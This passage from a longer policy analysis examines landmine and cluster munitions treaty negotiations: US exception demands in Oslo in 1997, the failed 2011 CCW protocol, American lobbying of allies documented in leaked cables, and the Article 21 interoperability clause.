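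On the second premise, the direct gain looks small. Clinton said that mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year, and that outside Korea the United States had already stopped using the dumb mines that caused these casualties. It had destroyed 1.5 million of them and planned to destroy another 1.5 million by 1999. The Korea exception also seems to carry little direct harm, because mines in an empty, guarded zone would have injured few civilians. So the argument depends almost entirely on what other states would have done.

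Delegates in Oslo thought that Russia and China would not sign any unambiguous ban, whatever the conference conceded to the United States. Yet even the campaigners thought American membership was valuable. The Institute for Policy Studies complains that American absence from the treaty gives "comfort and cover" to governments likely to use mines. If the United States had joined with special permission to use mines, it would have had less moral authority over those governments than a full member, but perhaps more than a state outside the treaty.

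The main objection to the third premise is that other states would have claimed the same exceptions. The Arms Control Association reports that Cuba, Sri Lanka, Ecuador and South Korea defended their right to use mines in self-defence when governments debated Austria's first draft, months before Oslo. In Oslo, Venezuela wanted to keep mines for emergencies that threatened its security or territory. Poorer countries would also have had reason to resent a treaty that banned their cheap mines but exempted expensive ones made mainly in the United States.

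Later signatures support the decision to refuse exceptions. By mid-2000, every country in the Americas except the United States and Cuba had signed the treaty, as had every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. The signatories included Ecuador, which had defended its use of mines, and Venezuela and Spain, which had seemed unlikely to sign when the Oslo talks ended. All three accepted a treaty without exceptions, though they would probably have asked for some if exceptions had been available.

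The risk that other states would use the same exception varied among the three demands. The exception for a UN command would have applied only in Korea, so a second state would have had to win its own amendment. That made the exception easy to contain but hard to defend as fair. A deferral open to every state would have been fairer but harder to contain. If newly laid mines in the states using it injured a hypothetical 500 people a year, the full nine years would have added 4,500 injuries, and American membership would have had to prevent at least as many elsewhere to offset them. The redefinition seems the worst of the three, because any army could have placed antipersonnel mines "near" an antitank mine and kept them permanently.

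The deferral was probably the only demand worth accepting. It would have made the American target of 2006 a legal obligation. Instead, the United States let that date pass and is still outside the treaty. A shorter deferral, or one limited to stockpiles, would have reduced the risk to civilians. But the administration never offered the deferral without the antitank exemption, and by the time it made its offer, in the third week of the conference, the other participants already had the votes for a complete ban. Maslen and Herby also recall that two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, and that the vast majority of states have observed it anyway. Delegates who knew that history had some reason to think they could do without the United States for a while.

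## The weaker cluster munitions protocol defeated in 2011

The United States tried to change the landmine ban itself in Oslo in 1997, but on cluster munitions it backed a separate agreement, a sixth CCW protocol. The protocol came close to adoption, and the ban's supporters stopped it only on the last afternoon of the negotiations.

Governments that offer a rival instrument usually call it complementary to the ban rather than an alternative. This is sometimes true, and one test is whether a state could belong to both agreements without the weaker one lowering the standard set by the stricter one. The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war easily passes. It requires states to clear unexploded munitions after a war and doesn't approve any weapon, so a member of the cluster munitions ban can join it without giving anything up. A list of cluster bombs that armies may keep is harder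 to reconcile with a treaty that prohibits them.

The landmine talks offer two partial precedents. The CCW's revised mines protocol of 1996 was weaker than the Mine Ban Treaty but came first, so there was no ban to undercut, and a state that later joined both just had to follow the stricter rules. In 1997 the United States chose the Conference on Disarmament as a rival forum for landmine talks, but they never began there and so produced no text to compete with the ban.

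### From a mandate to a draft

After the United States changed course in 2007, the CCW's members agreed to negotiate a protocol on cluster munitions. Grip's *Limiting conventional arms for humanitarian reasons* dates the decision to 2008. Under the mandate for the last round, government experts were to address the humanitarian impact urgently, "while striking a balance between military and humanitarian considerations." Both camps appealed to this wording, with South Africa complaining that the draft was not an urgent response and the United States praising the draft's balance.

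Negotiators failed to finish the protocol in November 2008. The US delegation's *Statement by U.S. Delegation to Group of Governmental Experts* (2008) defended a draft that would have stopped transfers of munitions made before 1990. But in *Statement on the Draft CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions*, Goose (2008), speaking for the campaign against the weapons, described "huge gulfs of disagreement" that barely narrowed all week. The talks made little progress until 2010, when a new chair, Jesus Domingo of the Philippines, proposed banning certain munitions made before 1980, according to Article 36.

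The United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011), which Domingo submitted on 1 June, sorted munitions first by age and then by design. It banned states from using, acquiring, stockpiling or retaining munitions made before 1 January 1980. States could keep newer munitions whose submunitions had at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism or a battery that runs down and leaves the submunition inert. The draft also banned newer munitions without a safeguard, but a state could delay that ban for eight years after the protocol entered into force, and then for four more. During the delay, a senior commander or a political authority had to approve any use of these munitions.

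States could not have delayed complying with the protocol's rules on transfers. The rules would have barred them from transferring munitions made before 1980 and most newer ones that lacked a safeguard. States could have transferred the permitted types made in the 1980s only under security agreements already in place.

The draft also exempted any munition, whatever its age, that produced no more than 1 per cent unexploded ordnance. William Lietzau, a Pentagon official, defended this standard at a press briefing, transcribed in the US State Department's *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011), as objective, measurable and closer to the humanitarian problem than some of the ban's criteria. The ban's definition excludes a munition only if it meets all of several conditions, including having fewer than ten submunitions, each with two safeguards.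 A limit on failures makes sense in principle, because unexploded submunitions injure people after a war.

In practice, armies would have relied on test results. Nystuen (2011), in *CCW Draft Protocol VI on Cluster Munitions*, gives the example of the M85, a submunition that Israel used in Lebanon in 2006. Its makers claimed a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, but conservative estimates from the field were above 12 per cent. If applied to all of the roughly four million submunitions that Israel fired in that war, a 1 per cent rate would mean 40,000 duds and a 12 per cent rate 480,000. The lower rate would have been a large improvement, but only if the weapons performed as well in mud and undergrowth as they did on a test range. A low failure rate also doesn't protect people who are in the target area during the attack.

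Lietzau also told reporters that the protocol would permit only weapons that met either the ban's criteria or the 1 per cent standard. But the draft let states permanently keep newer munitions that had a single safeguard, and set no limit on their failure rate.

### Two million munitions

Spector (2011) opened the American case at the review conference in Geneva on 14 November with *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol*. He said the 1980 rule would prohibit more than 2 million American munitions, containing more than 100 million submunitions, out of a stockpile of more than 6 million munitions. He added that this alone was more than the Convention on Cluster Munitions had prohibited for all its members combined. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, repeated both claims at a department briefing two days later.

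The share of the American stockpile is consistent with Koh's figure of about a third. The comparison with the ban is less certain. According to Grip, Germany had declared 67 million submunitions and Britain 39 million, so two members of the ban had together already given up 106 million. Unless "more than 100 million" meant well over 106 million, the claim fails when counted in submunitions, though it may hold for whole munitions. Koh also treated prohibiting weapons as equivalent to destroying them. He said that the protocol would "immediately lead to the destruction of 2 million clusters", but the draft only required states to start destroying the oldest stocks when it took effect and to finish "as soon as feasible."

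It is unclear how much the protocol would have changed on the ground. Human Rights Watch (2011) told the conference that most munitions over thirty years old were at or near the end of their shelf life, so armies would have had to scrap them anyway, at the same cost. It estimated that holdouts could go on using two-thirds of their stocks. That estimate fits the early years better than the later ones, because the ban on newer munitions without safeguards would eventually have covered what Spector called the vast majority of America's remaining operational stocks. However, a 2008 Pentagon policy already ruled out munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent after 2018. Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, reckoned that the protocol would let states use until 2026 everything made since 1980, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ICRC chief says proposed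 cluster bomb pact is weak*.

The draft might have mattered more for other countries. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reports that a Russian delegate put the producers' costs at "billions, not millions" of dollars, which suggests that the protocol would have imposed obligations on at least some countries. Ukraine's delegate said that it would prohibit over 60 per cent of his country's 700,000 tons (the Americans had said over a third) and require the clearance of 200,000 hectares of old Soviet training grounds. Ukraine had inherited most of this problem, and no treaty obliged it to give up the munitions.

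### A softer text from the ban's supporters

Austria, Mexico and Norway, three of the draft's firmest critics, tried to write an alternative they could accept. They submitted it in July 2011 and revised it in August as the United Nations' *Draft Alternative Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011).

| | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Chair's draft, June 2011 | Alternative text, August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
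| Made before 1980 | Banned | Banned on entry into force | Destroy as soon as feasible, oldest first |
| Newer, no safeguard | Banned | Banned, with a delay of up to 12 years | Destroy as soon as feasible |
| Newer, one safeguard | Banned | Allowed | Destroy as soon as feasible |
| Transfers | Banned | Allowed for some types | End as soon as feasible |
| Definition of the weapon | Yes | Yes, with wider exemptions | None |

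The alternative's obligations were in many ways weaker, and a reluctant army could decide for itself what was feasible. But it passed the test for a complementary instrument because it didn't list munitions that a state might keep, so a member of the ban could join it without approving any. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Bomb Protocol's Status Uncertain* reports that the three governments said they meant it as a compromise and that it did not represent their national positions.

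Campaigners welcomed the text, but two Republican senators, Jon Kyl and Richard Lugar, urged Secretary of State Hillary Clinton to resist it. Israel's delegate later complained that it had come late and was never meant to advance the talks. Koh had spoken of merging the two drafts, but the review conference never actively debated the alternative.

The Red Cross was also willing, in principle, to accept something less than a ban in the CCW. In a speech recorded in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2012), Kellenberger supported rules for states not yet ready to join the ban, if those rules complemented it. He also acknowledged that the 1980 cut-off should eventually lead to the destruction of the oldest weapons. One of his objections was that a single safeguard would be enough to make a munition legal. He expected this to lead to long-term investment in new munitions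 with exactly one safeguard.

Governments disagreed over the protocol both inside and outside the ban. The United States pushed hardest for the chair's draft, and China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave it at least tacit support. Pakistan, also outside the ban, objected that the dates and technical rules favoured some countries' products over others'. Among the ban's members, France and Australia wanted a protocol. Germany was ready to compromise but asked for a total ban on transfers and for parts of the alternative text. Ireland would negotiate on the chair's draft but disliked the 1980 cut-off and the long deferral. Its government later told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2012) that it had seen value in strong and binding commitments for states that could not yet join the ban. Denmark refused to support the draft.

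Britain's position is less clear. Human Rights Watch quotes the head of Britain's delegation telling the ban's members in Beirut in September 2011 that continued use of cluster munitions "should enrage us". IPS nevertheless lists Britain among the members of the ban that supported the protocol. The official record of the final meeting shows no British speaker on either side, and Britain did not join the statement that defeated the draft. It may have stayed silent to avoid angering campaigners at home by supporting the draft or annoying Washington by opposing it, but this is a guess.

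### The last afternoon

Early in the conference, 29 states had joined a statement saying there was no consensus on the draft, according to Article 36's *Strong resistance to US-led effort to permit cluster bomb use*. By Friday 25 November, 50 had joined. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) shows how the group used its size.

Spector noted complaints that the draft could seem to authorise the use of cluster munitions, and proposed deletions that included the word "use" in the articles on both older and newer munitions. The protocol would then regulate everything except use, which it would leave to the ban and to general law. Éric Danon of France, who had chaired much of the drafting, called this a genuine and very important concession.

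The American proposal to take "use" out of the list of prohibited acts was strange, though. It would have removed any implied permission to use the newer weapons, but also the explicit ban on using the old ones. The practical loss might have been small, since an army barred from keeping the old weapons could hardly use them, but the United States was still asking for a humanitarian protocol with no rule on using cluster munitions.

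After a 50-minute suspension, Costa Rica's delegate replied for 50 countries, including his own. He regretted that the amendments had arrived only hours before the conference ended, and said that the new text would permit continued production without prohibiting or regulating any form of use. The delegates did not reach consensus.

The conference president, a Bulgarian diplomat, asked anyway whether any party opposed adoption. The question surprised the Honduran delegate, who suggested that Costa Rica might repeat its statement. Nigeria's observer remarked that, in a less enlightened setting, people might take the question as a call for any country willing to oppose the United States to stand up. Mexico proposed that the president declare the lack of consensus so that 50 delegations would not have to confirm it one by one. The president suggested deleting the decision on the protocol from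 the final document, and the conference agreed.

Arms Control Today says more than 50 CCW parties opposed the protocol. That count is probably too high, because some of the 50 states had not joined the CCW. Israel's delegate complained about this, and about opponents that had never attended a meeting of the expert group.

### Is a weak treaty with the major powers better than a strong one without them?

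The case for the draft is one that supporters of any ban are likely to meet when the main military powers stay out. Spelled out in full, it goes like this:

1. States with 85 to 90 per cent of the world's cluster munitions are outside the ban and will not join it soon.
2. Enough of them would ratify the protocol.
3. It would make them give up weapons that they would otherwise keep.
4. It would not weaken the ban elsewhere.
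5. Some restraint on the largest stockpilers is better than none.
6. So the conference should adopt the protocol.

American officials talked mostly about the size of the stockpiles and the merits of some restraint, and their arguments on both were sound. Steve Goose of the Cluster Munition Coalition answered that Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands had joined the ban despite once being large users or producers. That was true, but the United States, Russia, China and India had not joined and still haven't fifteen years later.

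Ratification was less certain. Nystuen thought it unlikely that Russia, China or even the United States would ratify. When a reporter asked Koh whether any holdouts had promised to join, he named none and said the commitment lay in adopting the protocol. He also conceded that finding 67 votes in the Senate would be a challenge. But Senate approval was at least conceivable, because the United States had already joined all five existing CCW protocols and Kyl and Lugar had praised the 1 per cent standard.

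Whether the protocol would have removed weapons that states meant to keep depends on the ageing of the stocks and the lack of a deadline. The benefit seems likely to have been real for Ukraine and modest for the United States.

Most of the argument in Geneva was about whether the protocol would harm the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) quotes Goose as saying that the protocol would have given "political and legal cover" to states that wanted to keep using the weapons. Danon answered that a 20 per cent ceiling on some gas emissions does not legitimise pollution up to that level. He added that if a protocol could undermine the ban, the ban's supporters must have little faith in it.

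The analogy is loose, because states had not just agreed a treaty banning the gas. Nystuen had better evidence in that states outside the ban had disputed accusations of using cluster munitions even though no treaty forbade them to, presumably because they felt some stigma. With the protocol in force, such a state could admit the use and point out that the munition had a safeguard. She also feared that undecided states, and even signatories of the ban, would find the lower standard less burdensome. It is impossible to know how many would have switched, but the ban had been adopted only three years earlier, so the worry was reasonable.

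Opponents also warned that the protocol would weaken existing protections. Ecuador's delegate said no new instrument of humanitarian law had ever protected civilians less than an existing one. Israel's delegate found this puzzling, since states outside the ban had no specific limits on cluster munitions and the protocol would have given them some. She was right about those states, and the objection holds only if the ban already set a standard for everyone. The draft's supporters didn't agree on that either. Koh did not dispute that the ban contained "the operative norms in this area", Israel rejected its normative framework, and Danon thought it would take many years to know whether the rules bound non-members.

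The draft protocol preserved the rights and obligations of the ban's members, so the ban's stricter rules would still have applied to them. But the ban also commits its members to promote its norms and make their best efforts to discourage other states from using cluster munitions. Nystuen doubted that a government could do this in good faith while arguing for a text under which others might go on using them. France and Australia evidently thought it could. If the protocol had reduced use, voting for it would arguably have been a way of discouraging use, so this legal objection depends heavily on the claim that the protocol would have legitimised the weapon.

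Supporters also argued that the protocol would grow stronger, since its members would "endeavour to agree" on more comprehensive rules later. Lord Elton, a British peer speaking for the campaign, told delegates that such fine words were "like paint on the side of a ship." His criticism seems fair, because the clause set no date and required no result.

On balance, the opponents had the better case, though a narrower one than they claimed. The draft would have been worth accepting, even if it weakened the ban's authority somewhat, had it set a deadline for destroying the old stocks and not permanently allowed munitions with one safeguard. But its benefits depended on uncertain ratifications and on giving up weapons that many armies were about to retire anyway. Danon rightly called the rejection a gamble that stigma alone would restrain the holdouts.

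### Why consensus helped the ban

Consensus usually protects holdouts. Here it protected the ban, because the rule favours whoever is content with no decision. In 2006 no decision left cluster munitions legal everywhere, which suited the United States. By 2011 it left the Convention on Cluster Munitions as the only treaty specifically on the weapon, which suited Norway and Austria. The Oslo process had changed what a veto preserved. (In the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons there is no outside ban, so deadlock again suits the states that want no rules.)

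The consensus rule may well have decided the outcome. Treaty conferences normally need a two-thirds majority to adopt a text, as Nystuen points out, but the CCW's founders required members to adopt new protocols by consensus, as the convention itself had been. Under a two-thirds rule, 39 parties could have blocked the draft if all 114 had voted. It isn't clear that the 50 objectors would have had enough votes, since some were states outside the CCW and wavering members could have abstained.

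One objection was legally enough to block the protocol, but Nystuen warned against underestimating how hard it would be politically for a government to object. A small state that alone blocked a protocol backed by the United States, Russia and China would have taken all the blame, while fifty states could share it. The coalition's size also made the draft's failure look like a widely held judgment.

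The veto stopped adoption only inside the CCW, so the draft's supporters could still have signed much the same text among themselves, as the Oslo states had done with theirs. Instead, the United States said it would continue its own voluntary policy and encouraged others to take similar steps. This lends some weight to the suspicion of Alexander Kmentt, Austria's lead official on the subject, who told Arms Control Today that the ban's members were being asked for a "seal of approval for continued use." The holdouts needed Austria and Norway for that approval but not to limit their own weapons.

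## American lobbying of allies over the cluster munitions treaty

While the United States promoted its own protocol in the CCW, it also lobbied governments that were negotiating the ban. It never attended the Oslo process, even as an observer, so any influence it had on the treaty came through countries that did.

Diplomatic pressure means approaching another government in order to change what it decides. Unlike the exception demands of 1997, it requires no seat at the conference and offers the negotiators nothing in return. It comes in three grades:

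- Information: a government explains its own position or asks about the other's, without naming a consequence. In July 2008, for example, Washington answered British and Australian questions in the US State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008).
- Warning: it names a harm that it says the decision will cause, such as a legal obstacle to joint operations.
- Threat: it announces a harm that it will inflict itself if the decision goes ahead, and that it could choose not to inflict.

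An American threat increases the harm an ally would suffer by signing the treaty. A warning increases only the harm the ally expects, so it fails if the ally checks the claim and doesn't believe it. The two are hard to tell apart when the predicted harm is trouble working with American forces, because Washington would have some control over how much trouble there was.

Most of the evidence comes from State Department cables (messages between Washington and its embassies) that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2020) counts 428 cables about cluster munitions, from 100 locations.

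### Norway asks for proof

On 16 May 2007, shortly before the Oslo process meeting in Lima, diplomats from the US embassy in Oslo told Norway's foreign and defence ministries that Washington objected to the draft text. They considered the draft a total ban, and argued that the final treaty would probably look much like it and would damage joint operations.

The Norwegians dismissed most of the American arguments. They said the clause on penal sanctions came straight from the landmine treaty, which had not harmed the alliance. They asked for specific examples of operations that treaty had affected and for evidence that cluster munitions were militarily useful, adding that the cost of replacing old ones was a different matter. Norwegian studies had concluded that the weapons worked only in unpopulated areas, where Norway expected very few future wars.

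The embassy more or less conceded the point in a comment for Washington, writing that American claims "need some factual backing." The Americans were right about the treaty's likely scope, though. Norwegian officials insisted that they were not seeking a total ban and that the Lima text was only a basis for discussion, but the treaty adopted a year later banned nearly all cluster munitions.

### The argument moves to joint operations

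Late in 2007, American embassies gave officials in at least some NATO countries a paper titled "Potential Effects of Criminalizing NATO Interoperability". Borrie (2009) quotes it at length in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty based partly on interviews with officials. In the paper, the United States objected to two draft articles, including the one that forbade members to assist anyone with banned acts. It warned that if allies joined a treaty with such language, this would damage joint planning, training, procurement, logistics and operations in the field. Norway had drawn a comparison with the landmine treaty, and the Americans replied that the effects of that treaty were tolerable only because allies did not regard mines as central to their defence.

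Allies could act on the concern about interoperability more easily than on the claim about military usefulness, because they could change the text without giving up the ban. According to Borrie, interoperability increasingly preoccupied most of America's allies from the Vienna conference in December onward. In January 2008 Australian officials told the US embassy in Canberra that it was one of their three red lines. They also passed on a rumour that smaller countries such as Poland would leave the Oslo process because of their ties to the United States.

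NATO's ambassadors discussed the draft treaty on 13 May 2008, six days before the Dublin conference opened. The American ambassador, Victoria Nuland, reported the meeting to Washington in a cable published as the US State Department's *Corrected Copy* (2008). General Henault, chairman of the alliance's Military Committee, presented preliminary advice that a ban could hamper raising forces, planning, future operations, and agreements on bases and transit. Norway's ambassador objected that the advice assumed a total ban, when the stated goal was to ban munitions that cause "unacceptable harm". Nuland replied that she expected allies not to commit themselves to anything NATO's military authorities thought would harm operations. She asked them to get the troublesome provisions of Article 1 deleted, or at least substantially revised.

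The warning carried more weight because it came from NATO's own officers, and Britain's ambassador called it balanced and impartial. The only threat in Nuland's report came from an ally, the Czech Republic, whose ambassador said Prague would withdraw from the Oslo process unless the text changed. Canada's ambassador said Ottawa could not accept the provisions as drafted. Germany, Spain and several others thought only the Dublin conference could settle the matter. Spain and Portugal pointed out that states with these concerns needed more supporters because of the two-thirds rule.

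In Dublin, the United States could rely on governments with votes to ask for much of what it wanted. The conference kept the prohibition on assistance but added Article 21, an interoperability clause.

### A public warning about relief missions

While delegates were negotiating in Dublin, Stephen Mull, a senior State Department official, told reporters that under the draft treaty any American military ship would be "technically not able to get involved" in peacekeeping or disaster relief. He argued that American ships and units sometimes carry cluster munitions, so countries that joined the ban might have to close their ports to them. He mentioned the relief effort then under way after an earthquake in China and a storm in Burma.

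Human Rights Watch answered that no country had ever turned away a relief mission because of weapons that might be on board, although the landmine treaty had contained virtually the same provision for eleven years. It added that China and Burma were not taking part in the talks.

The comparison with landmines is imperfect if American ships are more likely to carry cluster munitions than landmines. But Mull's conclusion also assumes that the ports belong to members that read the treaty strictly, and that the navy won't unload the weapons or send a different ship. Washington could have chosen to do either, so his warning was close to a threat. It is hard to tell whether the warning influenced anyone, because delegates were already discussing how to clarify the provision.

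### Instructions before the signing

By December 2008 the treaty text was final, and the United States had largely stopped arguing with its NATO allies about whether to join. The State Department's *Demarche to NATO and Coalition Partners on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), sent on 1 December, gave instructions for a démarche, or formal approach to other governments. The Department expected at least 20 of its 25 NATO allies to sign.

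The State Department told its embassies in Turkey, Greece, Romania, Finland, Latvia and Poland to confirm that those governments would stay out of the treaty. It told most other embassies to ask whether the host government would sign, express appreciation for Article 21, and request consultation before any step that would "jeopardize military cooperation." The Department told its diplomats that a narrow reading of the article could have "consequences" for NATO operations, but the talking points it gave them included no penalty for signing. If one of the six governments did plan to sign, the diplomats were to use the same points about Article 21.

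The instructions reached well beyond NATO. The US State Department's *Retransmittal* (2008) records that the Department sent a version to its embassies in Micronesia, Palau and the Marshall Islands for information on 3 December. The embassies in Germany, Australia, Spain, Norway, Canada and Italy received separate instructions tailored to each country, and Washington was already consulting Britain and Japan directly, so the general version may be milder than what the most important allies heard.

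### Afghanistan signs anyway

The United States did try to keep Afghanistan from signing the treaty. In February 2008 President Hamid Karzai and his foreign minister, Rangin Spanta, assured the American ambassador that their country would not join. The Afghan government itself feared that the treaty would hamper the fight against the insurgency. *Afghanistan Signs Cluster Bomb Treaty* (Gibbs and Semple, 2008) quotes an official in Karzai's administration as saying the Americans had made it clear "that they would prefer that Afghanistan stay out of it."

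Afghanistan came to the signing conference in Oslo as an observer. Soraj Ghulam Habib, a 17-year-old who had lost both legs to a cluster munition, met the Afghan ambassador, Jawed Ludin, there and told him that Afghans wanted a ban, according to an Associated Press report republished by CRIN (2008). On 3 December Karzai overruled Spanta and, without consulting Washington, had Ludin sign. A week later, parts of Karzai's foreign ministry still seemed unaware of the change. Ludin credited campaigners and victims with changing the president's mind, but also said the treaty's article on joint operations had made the reversal possible.

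On 29 December 2008, the US State Department told its embassy in Kabul to urge Afghanistan to read Article 21 of the treaty as allowing American forces to store, move and use cluster munitions on Afghan territory (*Demarche to Afghanistan On Cluster Munitions*). The embassy was to raise the matter quietly, below the level of ministers, and to say that a narrow reading would impair the defence of American, Afghan and allied soldiers.

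That warning looks exaggerated. The Department described the American stockpile in Afghanistan as "very small" and admitted that conditions there might not suit the weapons. Gibbs and Semple report that a NATO policy had banned their use in the country since 2007. But Washington did not use its most obvious means of pressure. It had given Afghanistan nearly $167.5 million since 1993 to deal with mines and unexploded munitions, and the instructions mention the money only as proof of goodwill.

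Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2011) says that Afghanistan signed "despite heavy pressure from the US". The cables and the Afghan officials' accounts support a milder description, that the US expressed a strong preference and asked for assurances at the highest level. The difference may not have mattered much to a government that depended on American troops. Afghanistan ratified the treaty in September 2011.

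### American munitions on British territory

Britain changed course during the Dublin conference. In a letter of 28 May 2008, quoted in its *Human Rights Inquiry—FAC Questions*, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office was still telling a parliamentary committee that the British M85 was not a "dumb" cluster munition because it could self-destruct. Two days later the conference adopted a treaty that banned the M85. The Guardian's *US cluster bombs to be banned from UK* (2008) reported that Britain also proposed to end American storage of cluster bombs at bases on its soil. In June the government said it did not think the treaty legally required foreign stocks to be removed, but that it would seek their removal within eight years.

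According to the US State Department's *U.S.-UK Cluster Munitions Dialogue* (2009), Nicholas Pickard of the Foreign Office told the Americans at a meeting on 6 May 2009 that ministers now wanted the munitions removed by 2013, about five years sooner than planned. He also confirmed that Britain was prepared to allow temporary storage for specific operations, case by case.

Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean with a large American base, was the main difficulty. Most of the cluster munitions there were on American ships, where Britain would let them stay. Moving them to aircraft would require a temporary exception.

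Pickard advised against settling the exception until Parliament had completed ratification. Ministers could then tell members that the government had asked for the munitions to be removed by 2013, without "complicating/muddying the debate" by mentioning exceptions. The Americans asked for confirmation that Britain would consider requests operation by operation. They said that the Pentagon had not budgeted for removal by 2013, but named no consequence if Britain insisted on that deadline.

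After the cable became public, Thomas Nash of the Cluster Munition Coalition complained that the United States was "seeking to determine British policy". The cable only partly supports this. American officials had suggested changes to a letter that the British foreign secretary would send them, but the British made the request for removal and gave the advice about Parliament. Chris Bryant, who as a minister had taken the ratification bill through Parliament, disputed that an exception was possible. He argued in The Independent's *Ex-minister* (2010) that the law was too tightly drawn and that Britain might have led the Americans "up the garden path".

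In November 2010 Britain announced that no foreign stockpiles remained in the country or its territories, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*. The announcement came three years before the deadline and six months after Britain ratified the treaty. It may not cover munitions on ships off Diego Garcia, and it doesn't show whether Britain would have granted a temporary exception if Washington had asked for one.

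### Failure on membership, success on content

Eighteen of NATO's 26 members, including Britain, signed the treaty in Oslo. Nash, writing for Article 36, concludes that the United States tried to stop its allies from signing and failed. That describes the result fairly, but the cables show that Washington asked most allies to change the treaty or interpret it generously, and clearly asked only Afghanistan not to join. Lobbying may have helped to keep a few governments out. Poland is the most likely case because the Australians had heard that its ties to the United States would determine its decision, but that was a rumour, and Poland had its own strategic reasons for not signing.

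The text on joint operations moved toward the American position, but American pressure was not the only cause. In the 1997 mine ban treaty, most of the same allies had accepted nearly the same prohibition on assistance without a comparable clause. Borrie thinks their later concern "largely resulted from US pressure". But military lawyers in Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan also believed that American forces were more likely to use cluster munitions than mines, and that their own soldiers therefore faced a greater risk of prosecution. Several of these countries had troops serving alongside the Americans in Afghanistan.

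Both explanations are probably right. The legal risk gave allies a reason to listen, and American diplomats made that risk hard to ignore by raising it in one capital after another and then at NATO. Without the lobbying, some allies would probably still have asked for a clause, though perhaps fewer would have, and less insistently.

The United States' success in shaping the treaty's content also made it more likely to fail at keeping its allies from joining. The Arms Control Association reports that the compromise on military cooperation made it easier for NATO allies to sign, as it did for Afghanistan. That suited the United States only if it cared more about operating with its allies than about keeping them outside the ban.

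### One government's account of its own conversations

The American officials who wrote the cables were reporting to other American officials and had reasons to make themselves look effective. For example, the cable about the NATO meeting, which describes Nuland's rebuttal of Norway as strong and the support for Norway as tepid, went out under her name. Other evidence supports parts of the cables' account. Officials from several countries told Borrie that Washington kept raising its concerns with them throughout 2007 and up to the Dublin conference, while publicly dismissing the Oslo process.

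These cables contain no explicit American threat to punish an ally for signing. That is weak evidence that nobody made one, since an official could have done so by telephone or through the Pentagon without it appearing in an embassy's reports. Most of the December cables are instructions, so they show what Washington wanted its diplomats to say but not what they said or how their hosts replied.

No comparable leak exists for Russia or China. They appear in the American cables mostly in complaints by others, such as a Norwegian remark that the Chinese had shown no willingness to discuss restrictions and an Australian complaint about Russian "stonewalling" in the CCW. The United States may therefore look like the most active lobbyist partly because its messages leaked. It also had far more allies in the Oslo process than Russia or China, and so more reason to lobby.

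## The clause that protects joint operations with states outside the treaty

An interoperability clause lets a member of a weapons ban keep fighting beside an ally that hasn't given up the weapon. The member must still give it up, whereas the exceptions that the United States demanded at the 1997 landmine talks would have let members keep or lay mines themselves. The outside state benefits without joining the treaty, and its allies negotiate the clause. The clearest case is Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which negotiators settled in Dublin in May 2008.

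### How a staff officer could break the law

Article 1 of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) forbids members to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons. It also forbids them to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so, including states that never joined. Article 9 requires each member to enforce these bans with criminal penalties on people under its jurisdiction. Article 19 rules out reservations, so a government cannot exempt its own forces when it joins.

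An officer from a member state might help plan an air campaign with American forces, and American aircraft might later drop cluster bombs on one of the targets. A prosecutor in her own country could argue that she assisted in their use, even though she never handled one. The treaty doesn't define "assist". British delegates in Dublin pointed out that their own criminal law treats as an accessory anyone who "aids, abets, counsels or procures" an offence, which could cover much ordinary staff work.

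Governments had accepted such wording before. *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (Corsi and Rogers, 2008), a memorandum that two Harvard law students wrote for the delegates, traces it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and finds it almost unchanged in the treaties banning chemical weapons and landmines. The drafters of the cluster munitions treaty had softened it a little in 2007 by dropping the words "in any way". Corsi and Rogers thought the allies' fears were overstated and suggested that governments could clarify the meaning of "assist" in statements at the conference, declarations on ratification and national laws, without changing the treaty.

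### Article 21, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of Article 21 requires members to encourage other states to join. Paragraph 2 requires them to inform non-members of members' obligations, promote the treaty's norms and make their "best efforts" to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions. The plan members adopted in Dubrovnik in 2015 linked Article 21 to a commitment to condemn any documented use by any actor, as the advocacy group Article 36 points out.

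The treaty's presidency has since described the duty more broadly, referring in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan (2022-2026)* (2026) to an obligation to discourage "in every possible way" production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. Paragraph 2 mentions only use. The broader duty might follow from the requirement to promote the treaty's norms, but a government that wanted to do less could fairly cite the paragraph's narrower wording.

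Paragraph 3 allows members, their soldiers and their nationals to engage in military cooperation and operations with non-members that "might engage" in banned activities. This applies "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", as long as the cooperation is in accordance with international law.

Under paragraph 4, that permission does not authorise a member to do any of four things:

- develop, produce or otherwise acquire cluster munitions
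- itself stockpile or transfer them
- itself use them
- expressly request their use where the choice of munitions is within its exclusive control

The restriction on requests is odd because an officer who alone controls the choice of munition would normally give an order rather than make a request. The restriction doesn't apply if American aircraft fly the mission and American officers choose the bombs. The list also omits assistance, which caused most of the later disagreement.

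### Two weeks in Dublin

The conference's Irish president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, asked the Swiss ambassador Christine Schraner Burgener to find a compromise on joint operations. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) reports that she tried to keep the talks to fewer than 20 delegations because the subject was of core importance to only a few states, but that talks on the definition of a cluster munition were open to campaigners and other observers. By the end of the first week, her group had broadly agreed to cover joint operations in a new article and leave Article 1 unchanged. Early in the second week, America's allies were fairly comfortable with the protection for their soldiers.

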